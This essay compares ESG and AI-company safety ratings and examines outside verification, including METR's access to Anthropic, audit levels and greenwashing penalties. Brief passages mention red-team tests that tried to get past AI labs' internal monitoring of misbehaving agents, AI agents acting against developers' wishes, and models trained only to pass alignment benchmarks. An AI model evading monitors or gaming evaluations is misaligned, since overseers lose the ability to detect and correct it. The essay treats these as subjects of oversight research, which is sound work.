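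The study also found a "rater effect", often called a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, even after the researchers allowed for the company and category being scored. One possible reason is that raters assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects all its scores. Another possible reason, which came up in conversations with S&P Global, is that some raters won't give a good score to a company that leaves the relevant question on their questionnaire blank, however well it performs.

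### What shared categories would fix

A taxonomy that only lists categories would mainly reduce disagreement about scope, or which topics to cover. Raters could still assess a company's performance on each topic differently. By the study's main estimate, more than half of the disagreement would remain.

The EU taxonomy goes further because many of its technical screening criteria also specify the measurement, as with the emissions limit for geothermal power. An AI safety taxonomy with headings such as "interpretability research" or "dangerous capability testing" would do the same only where someone could write an equally definite test.

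Berg and colleagues recommended that regulators require raters to map their data to a common taxonomy, while leaving them free to choose their own methods. An investor could then see exactly where two raters disagree, and could replace one rater's water score with another's. The researchers expected this to make raters compete on the quality of their measurements.

A year later, the same three researchers and a colleague argued against standardising the ratings (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023). They said it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and give raters less reason to improve it. Their paper, *The Signal in the Noise*, reports that more than 60% of an ESG score is noise, but that the ratings still contain useful information.

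They also object that a single score requires someone to decide how much each issue matters, which people reasonably disagree about. A weighted average lets a company make up for treating one group of employees worse by treating another better, which most people would find unacceptable. The EU taxonomy's "do no significant harm" rule prevents such trade-offs.

The 2023 article instead recommends that regulators standardise what companies disclose, make raters publish their methods, and encourage shared categories. Raters would then differ only in their opinions of the same facts. Even carbon data still falls short of this. Trucost, a data provider, had to estimate about 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy, and about 95% of its figures for emissions elsewhere in their supply chains.

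### More disclosure can increase disagreement

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, contrary to what one might expect. The study compared how much each company disclosed with how far apart its ratings were, using companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016.

Their explanation is that raters have no agreed way to interpret what they read. When a company publishes nothing about workplace injuries, raters may make similar assumptions. Suppose it then reports four injuries per million hours worked. The raters now have more to disagree about. One compares the figure with the industry average and approves, another compares it with the previous year's three and marks the company down, and a third wants to know whether contractors are included.

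This account predicts more disagreement about outcomes, such as injury rates, than about policies, such as whether the company has a safety policy. The study found this pattern, and also found that disclosure increased disagreement more for outcomes than for policies.

The correlation alone does not show that disclosure causes disagreement. Oil and mining companies, for example, may publish more because they attract criticism, and raters may disagree about them for the same reason. The researchers therefore studied rules that forced companies in some countries to disclose more ESG information, and compared how disagreement changed for those companies and for companies elsewhere. Disagreement rose after the rules arrived, which supports the causal explanation.

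This makes it less likely that standard disclosure will lead raters to agree, but doesn't rule it out. Many disclosure rules of that period listed the topics companies had to cover but didn't specify how to calculate the figures. A rule that specified the calculation might reduce disagreement about the facts, but raters would still need a benchmark to decide whether four injuries is a good result.

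The finding also doesn't mean that disclosure is bad for the public, since raters who agree only because they lack information can all be wrong. For AI, a published result from a test of dangerous abilities is worth having even if experts interpret it differently. But settling which company is safest will take longer than supporters of disclosure might hope, and raters will agree most easily on whether a company has a policy.

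The EU has followed much of the researchers' advice about raters. A 2024 regulation, which has applied since July 2026, requires most firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU to obtain authorisation and puts them under ESMA's supervision. They must publish information about their methods and data, disclose the weights if they combine environmental, social and governance scores, and manage conflicts of interest. These rules should make differences in scope and weight easier to see, but differences in measurement will probably persist because raters can still choose their own methods.

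### How AI companies score

Several groups now rate AI companies' safety practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's scores for 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

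| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | SaferAI, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Not rated |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not rated |
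| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated |

SaferAI did not rate the four companies without a published framework. It also scored seven companies that the institute left out, including Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest of the seven at 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Only five companies have scores from both groups, far too few for firm statistics. SaferAI ranks those five in the same order as the institute does overall, except that it puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.7 when the same SaferAI scores are compared with the institute's previous edition, from December 2025, which placed xAI fourth and Meta sixth. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, 14 would give a correlation of at least 0.7, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well about one time in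 nine.

Nobody could repeat the ESG study's regression either, because it estimated the weights of dozens of categories from 924 companies, while the institute rates only nine companies on 37 indicators. We can still classify the differences between AI raters by reading their methods, but we can't reliably estimate what percentage of the disagreement each difference explains.

### Scope: promises or conduct

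The two groups differ most in what they assess. SaferAI looks only at a company's framework, while the institute also considers benchmark results, lawsuits, whistleblowing, safety research and, since this year, military work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only disclosure.

This matters most for companies whose conduct and documents differ. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had promised to share them. They score frameworks at face value, so the missing report did not lower xAI's score. The institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors.

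Stelling and colleagues attribute their unusual ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind mainly to what each rating covers. Meta's framework describes specific ways a disaster could happen and commits the company to more detailed monitoring after release. Other raters also give credit for published research and model reports. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

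Some choices about what a rating should cover depend on values. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Someone who opposes the ban would not count endorsing the statement as a safety practice. People who agree on every fact about a company's defence contracts may also disagree about whether those contracts belong in a safety rating.

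### Measurement: two readings of the same framework

For its safety framework grades, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but had its own experts do the grading. The two sets of grades therefore have nearly the same scope, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this field. They again rank the companies in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind.

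The scores give very different impressions, though. Anthropic's B− suggests decent work with room for improvement, while 34% looks like a clear failure. SaferAI bases its standard on industries with decades of practice at managing risk, and says low scores may be natural in such a young field. The ESG study would have missed this kind of disagreement because it rescaled every rater's scores to the same average before comparing them. The disagreement matters for AI safety because the public wants to know whether any company is safe enough, as well as which one is best.

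Some of the apparent disagreement may also reflect changes in the documents. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework from May 2025, whereas the institute's reviewers considered a 2026 version in which the company had weakened its commitment to pause. Other companies had revised their frameworks too.

When raters choose their own tests, their results can diverge much more. In Stein-Perlman (2025), xAI scores 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. A year later, the institute gave xAI a D for information sharing and Google DeepMind a B−. The headings sound alike, but the institute's also covers other things, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. A shared list of categories would have prevented this only if it also defined what belonged in each one.

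Vague frameworks are harder to measure. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Two careful readers can easily disagree about whether such a company has set a threshold. SaferAI gives less credit for "may" than for "will", which lowered Google DeepMind's score. But SaferAI mostly checks whether a commitment exists, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that is far too high.

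### Weight: small, except in close contests

SaferAI gives each of its four areas a quarter of the total. The scores of Meta and Google DeepMind show when this choice matters:

| Area | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 20% | 27% |
| Governing risk decisions | 15% | 11% |
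| Overall | 21% | 20% |

If the treatment of risks counted for a little over a third of the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. Meta's one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence of which framework is better.

No such change would put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in the institute's index, because Google DeepMind has the higher grade in all six areas. The institute averages the areas equally, but lets each reviewer decide which indicators matter most within an area. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether two reviewers disagreed about the facts or about their importance. SaferAI publishes its weights, and for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion it also publishes a score, its reasons and supporting quotations. Readers can apply different weights or challenge a particular judgement.

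### When AI raters agree

Both groups rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thinks any company is doing well. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings share sources. The institute used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and all three rely heavily on what the companies publish. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful. If a company exaggerated convincingly, every rater could give it too much credit.

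The institute's ratings may show a halo effect too. The five companies that answered its questionnaire are also its top five. xAI did not answer this time, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, though a small one, and the answers also give reviewers more evidence to reward. But companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and reviewers had other serious complaints about xAI. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

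A high rank can also become a safety claim. Anthropic could truthfully advertise the highest grade in the index without mentioning that it was a C+. One of the institute's reviewers complained of "safety-washing" by companies that present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely particular models perform in use. A newer tracker rates only models' behaviour, not company governance. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the tracker found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, and that models with publicly available weights did worst.

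A regulator could require any company that advertises a safety rating to state the rater, the date, the full scale and what the rating covers. "First of nine, with 2.66 out of 4.3, for company practices up to June 2026" is much harder to misread than "top-rated for safety". The institute could help by publishing its reviewers' anonymous grades for each indicator, which would let outsiders see where reviewers disagree about a company and where only about what matters.

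## When outside verification works

Raters of AI companies mostly score what the companies publish and have to assume it is true. Verification should make that assumption unnecessary. A third party, someone other than the company making a claim and the people it hopes to persuade, examines the evidence and reports whether the claim is true.

People use "audit" for several different jobs. Strictly, an auditor compares evidence with a standard set in advance, such as an accounting rule or a pollution limit, and reports whether the company meets it. An evaluator measures what a system can do or tends to do, and may have no pass mark. A rater combines many judgements into a score, and the ESG and AI rankings show how far careful raters can differ. Suppose a developer claims to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons before release. An auditor would look for dated records of the tests,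 an evaluator would test the model again, and a rater might give the company a B for testing.

The central problem is that the company being checked usually chooses and pays the checker. A checker may therefore lose a client by reporting bad news and gain others through a reputation for leniency.

In the earlier arithmetic, *q* was the chance that outsiders expose a false claim. With a verifier it has two parts. If *d* is the chance that an honest checker would detect the falsehood, and *h* is the chance that a checker who detects it will report it, then

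*q* = *d* × *h*

A skilled auditor who depends on the client might have a *d* of 0.9 and an *h* of 0.1, so *q* is 0.09. An honest auditor who can't observe what matters might have a *d* of 0.1 and an *h* of 1, so *q* is 0.1. The public gets about the same protection from both, but the remedies are very different, and making the auditor independent helps only in the first case.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

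The best evidence on how to raise *h* comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there have to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

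The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating with the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated about 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

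Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. So at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke this limit were reported as meeting it.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Poor training or bad equipment can't explain the difference, since the same people were doing the same job.

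The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the plants under the old rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. They faced the greatest risk from honest readings, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The parts of the package support each other. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a false reading, mainly by keeping the client, and loses *L* if a repeat reading exposes it, which happens with probability *r*. The auditor comes out ahead by lying whenever *G* is larger than *rL*. If *r* is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter lying. Random assignment shrinks *G*, because the plant can no longer offer next year's contract as a reward, so a modest penalty is enough.

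Every treated plant in the Gujarat experiment got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how well any single part would work alone. An AI company that changes only how it pays its evaluators therefore can't cite the result as evidence that this change works.

The setting was also favourable. The pollutants had legal limits, instruments could measure them, and there were enough competent auditors to make random assignment practical. A regulator backed the audits and could punish plants. AI safety has few of these advantages, and without a regulator I would not expect honest reports to change companies' behaviour as much. The result about the auditors probably applies better to AI, because it depends on professionals wanting to keep their clients, which is not specific to pollution.

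### What carbon-credit auditors cannot see

Carbon credits show how verification fails when *d* is low. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. The project's developer calculates the reduction using a method approved by a crediting programme, and usually hires the accredited auditor who checks the calculation. The programme then issues the credits.

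Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They accepted only studies that compared projects with something credible, such as similar land outside the project. The project types covered had produced 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. For each project, they estimated

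achievement ratio = *A* × (*B* − *P* − *L*) / *C*

*C* is the number of credits issued and *P* is what the project emitted. *L* is leakage, the emissions the project shifted elsewhere. *B* is the baseline, or what would have been emitted without the project. *A* runs from 0 to 1 and measures additionality, or how much the project depended on money from credits to go ahead.

Suppose the developer of a forest project predicts that logging would cause 100,000 tonnes of emissions without the project. The project emits 20,000 tonnes and doesn't shift any emissions elsewhere, so the developer receives 80,000 credits. If logging would have caused only 30,000 tonnes, the true reduction is 10,000 tonnes, and at most 12.5% of the credits represent real reductions. An auditor could measure the project's own emissions perfectly and still miss the error in the developer's prediction.

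| Type of project | Credits matched by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying waste sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |

Overall, Probst and colleagues put the share of credits backed by real reductions at less than 16%, although their own totals give 16.5% (812 million of the 972 million credits were unsupported). The two zeros are partly a convention, because the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction, which is weaker than showing there was none. But the estimate doesn't account for credits counted twice or forests that later burn down, so it may still be too high.

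The American forest projects show how a well-intentioned verifier can go wrong. The rules often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in that region. Landowners who had logged lightly for decades were already above the average, so they could enrol, change nothing and collect credits for the difference. An auditor who counted every tree honestly would still approve the project, because the trees existed.

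Chemical plants could move the baseline themselves. Some in Russia abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Here too, an auditor could confirm that a plant had destroyed the gas.

Researchers with no credits to sell also struggle with baselines. Two groups studied the same 26 forest projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5%. Their project-by-project results had a correlation of only 0.4, lower than the average between two ESG raters. Both groups had to use other land to estimate what would have happened to each forest without the project, because no one can observe that directly.

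Carbon auditors also have the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed, so the baseline can't explain the whole shortfall. But an auditor assigned at random would apply the same regional average and approve the same forest. Better measurement helps more, where it is possible. Among methods for crediting cookstove projects, the one that meters stove or fuel use directly carried the lowest risk of excess credits. The others rely partly on surveys, in which people may give the answers the developer wants.

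### AI claims with and without a baseline

AI companies make some claims that can be checked against a fixed limit, as a Gujarat auditor checks a reading, and others that have to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, as a carbon auditor does with a project.

Outside checkers need no baseline to assess the claim "We ran this test before release" or a claim that an internal monitoring system catches AI agents when they misbehave. They can test the second claim by trying to get past the system. *Updates*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two such tests. In one, published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring. The other, published in October, took place at OpenAI and involved an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such a test is better at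 disproving a claim than confirming one, because a more inventive attacker might succeed where the first failed.

Claims about slowing down are much closer to carbon credits. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. To verify that a company slowed down *for safety*, a checker has to know how fast it would otherwise have gone. A company that is short of chips could present an unavoidable delay as a safety measure, much as a landowner can earn carbon credits for trees that nobody meant to cut.

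The company could instead promise to keep the computing power it uses for training in a given quarter within a stated limit. An auditor could then compare the total with the limit. The limit might be too generous, but everyone could see that, and nobody would have to guess at the company's private plans.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows how much the result depends on the comparison, even when the checker is careful and has good access. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1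 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Those figures at least compare Anthropic with its own recorded past. METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which required it to imagine Anthropic's researchers working without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. If the law set that limit at twice the historical rate, the same company could be within it or well over it, depending on which of METR's analyses the regulator used. The law would therefore have to specify the method of measurement as well as the limit.

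### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In the accord, the companies promised "robust internal controls", a partnership with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

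Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the means of enforcement were unclear when he announced it. According to the accord's text, though, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

An audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. This is useful, but a company could write undemanding procedures and follow them perfectly.

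Judged by the other Gujarat conditions, the promised audits look weaker than the system Duflo and colleagues set out to fix. A company that "partners" with an auditor presumably chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. But the Gujarat auditors at least had to report to a regulator on whether plants met legal limits, while the accord's auditors report to the company's board.

Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. The committee could assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a common fund, though this is not among the quoted steps. That arrangement would bring the accord much closer to the Gujarat reform.

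### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks.

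METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic gave up any right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out these terms.

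The table compares the arrangements on the conditions that Gujarat changed, and adds the standard that the checker applies.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Random assignment | Apparently the company | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Not settled in the quoted steps | METR's donors |
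| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The company's board | The public, after redactions |
| Who re-checks | No routine re-check | Technical staff, for about 20% of readings | Nobody named | Nobody so far |
| Standard | Legal limits | Legal limits | The company's own controls | Often the company's own thresholds |

METR's strongest point as an outside verifier is how it is funded. It relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. It took no fee for the study of research speed, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

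METR's review depends on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points to METR's own disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

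METR stands to lose continued access, much as the auditors in Gujarat stood to lose their fees. Access may matter more to METR than a fee would, because METR can't do this kind of work without it. The comparison with bank examiners also fails here, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

### What METR has been willing to publish

METR's record is better than Gyges's account suggests. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automated AI research were low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of the argument rested on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to give much evidence about the overall risk.

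The next review found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

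METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have discovered how much less certainty the private one expressed. METR's access raised *d*, and METR then published its findings.

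These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, but they can't show that it reports everything. A checker might be frank about a weak survey but less frank about something that could end the relationship. Outsiders see only the findings METR chose to publish, just as Gujarat's regulator once saw only the readings that auditors chose to submit. METR also conceded after an earlier review of Anthropic that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

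### The missing re-check

A second checker would help with both worries, but would so far have little evidence to work with. METR published the study of research speed on the same day as its review. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews for the study. Anthropic had the right to remove "any non-public information", a much broader category than those it had announced in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

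The difference may be because METR began the study in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower terms. The study is therefore a poor guide to how the October agreement will work.

Anthropic said its reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since a faster race could make everyone less safe. But a company that mainly wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence.

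Within these limits, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is far better than silently omitting evidence because readers know what is missing, even if they have to take METR's word for what it shows.

Companies don't always redact so heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the risk METR studied.

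The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British House of Commons business committee, which asked Anthropic for the full study of research speed on 27 November. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

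The Gujarat re-checks suggest that Byrne's request is reasonable in principle. The technical staff there kept the auditors honest by taking the readings again and reporting to someone who could act on a mismatch, without having to publish the results. A company can likewise let a second checker see information that it keeps secret from competitors.

A parliamentary committee is not well equipped to repeat METR's analysis, though, and would need to appoint someone who is. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic on model safety, would be an obvious candidate. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's plan to seek evaluators' records could provide another route.

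Re-checks also take less time when the original work is easy to repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A second team can rerun a benchmark in a day or two, but repeating eleven weeks of interviews and judgement would take much longer, and people may not give the same answers twice.

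### Audit standards and levels of assurance

An auditor needs specific claims to check and a reliable way to test them, and for the gravest AI risks an auditor mostly lacks both. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks don't settle the question, because training may have taught the model only to do well on those benchmarks.

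An auditor of loss-of-control risk can examine the system but doesn't know which measurements would reveal the danger. This keeps *d* low for a different reason than in the carbon baseline case, where a forest auditor knows what a tonne of carbon is but can't observe what would have happened without the project.

Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards through that debate. The redactions in METR's study directly undermine this. If evaluators read the evidence in private and publish only their conclusions, people may learn to trust particular evaluators, but nobody else learns how to evaluate the evidence or what a sufficient argument for safety looks like.

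Until standards exist, it would help to know how thorough a check was. Accountants already distinguish two levels. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the accounts are sound. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less and states only that nothing came up to suggest they are wrong. Neither is a guarantee, but readers who know the terms can tell how thorough the check was. They can't tell this about an AI model described only as "independently evaluated".

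*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. Its four "AI assurance levels" range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Given what METR has admitted about gaming, its reviews have been well short of the top level.

A level of assurance describes how thoroughly a company was checked, not how well it did, and advertising could easily confuse the two. A developer might advertise a high level even though the auditors had found its safeguards to be poor. A regulator that adopted such levels would have to require companies to publish the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

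Auditors could begin with a company's promises to run named tests, and check whether it ran them on the version it released and acted on the results. The evidence is in company records, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer.

The Gujarat rules look feasible for such audits. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random within each speciality, and pay them from a levy on developers. Where only one group has the necessary expertise, random assignment is impossible, and the system would have to rely more on the re-check. The auditors would also need a legal right of access, so that a company could not end an unwelcome audit by withdrawing it.

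## What greenwashing cases punish, and what they deter

Exposing a false claim discourages the next one only if the company loses something for making it. Regulators have mostly imposed that loss through general laws against deceiving customers and investors. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024), a judgment against a pension provider, notes that Australia had no statute specifically against greenwashing, so its regulators relied on the ordinary bans on misleading conduct. Most such cases don't require a taxonomy or a ruling on what "sustainable" ought to mean, because the court compares what a company said with what it did.

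### What a regulator has to prove

The same court set out the Australian test in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd* (2024), a case against the trustee of a pension fund called Active Super. The regulator has to do four things:

1. Identify the exact statement.
2. Show that the company made it in the course of business.
3. Establish what it conveyed to its audience.
4. Show that, with that meaning, it misled people or was likely to.

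In the third step, the judge considers how an ordinary and reasonable member of the audience would read the statement in its context. The judge disregards readers who are very ignorant, very expert, or unusually careful or careless. A company therefore can't rely on a technical meaning that only its own specialists would recognise.

A promise about the future can't be checked against the facts on the day a company makes it, so the court looks at whether the company had reasonable grounds for it. Mercer had no reasonable grounds for saying that its sustainable options would exclude certain investments, because its policies allowed them. Most voluntary AI safety commitments are also promises about the future, and a developer's internal plans and budgets could show whether it had reasonable grounds for making them.

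American and Australian law take account of a statement's importance in different ways. The American rule for fund advisers covers only "material" facts, those that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. In Australia, importance mainly affects the size of the penalty. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the judge treated the offence as more serious because the false claims concerned the fund's main selling point. The harm was that investors lost the chance to invest according to their values, and the regulator did not argue that anyone had lost money.

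None of this requires proof that the company meant to deceive, which is how Europe's financial supervisors define greenwashing too.

### Five penalties

| Case | What the company said | The contrary fact | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, United States, 2023 | Its analysts had to consider ESG risks, and every investment team used its ESG ratings | About 54% of sampled research notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG | $19m |
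| DWS, Germany, 2025 | It was a "leader" in ESG, which was part of its "DNA" | Prosecutors concluded that this did not match reality | €25m |
| Mercer, Australia, 2024 | Seven "Sustainable Plus" options excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels | Six of the seven held such companies | A$11.3m |
| Vanguard, Australia, 2024 | It screened the bonds in an "ethically conscious" fund | About 74% of the fund by value was unscreened | A$12.9m |
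| Active Super, Australia, 2025 | It had ruled out gambling, coal mining, oil sands and Russia | It held companies in each category, directly or through other funds | A$10.5m |

DWS is a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. The SEC, the American markets regulator, describes DWS's conduct in *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023). In 2019 the company paid for a magazine interview headed "When ESG is in your DNA", in which an executive said that every investment team used its ESG ratings. DWS's reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the correction never reached the published version and nobody noticed. Some senior portfolio managers had not heard of the ESG policy or weren't sure it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019, the team responsible for the policy was one employee in Frankfurt. In late 2020, staff sampled the research notes and found that few mentioned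 ESG, but the company left both the policy and the interview online.

DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings. In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS pointed out that the SEC had not found that staff ignored ESG, only that DWS lacked procedures to show they were considering it. The distinction is fair, since an analyst can think about a company's pollution without writing it down. But DWS had told clients that its analysts followed a policy, and it had no way of knowing whether they did. An AI developer that says all its teams follow its safety policy is making the same kind of claim and would need records to support it.

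The German case went further, because boasts such as "leader" are usually too vague to disprove. ESG Dive reports that prosecutors fined DWS for a "negligent infringement" involving its marketing, documentation and controls. AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that the company accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Because DWS accepted the fine, no court had to decide whether the slogans alone would have justified it.

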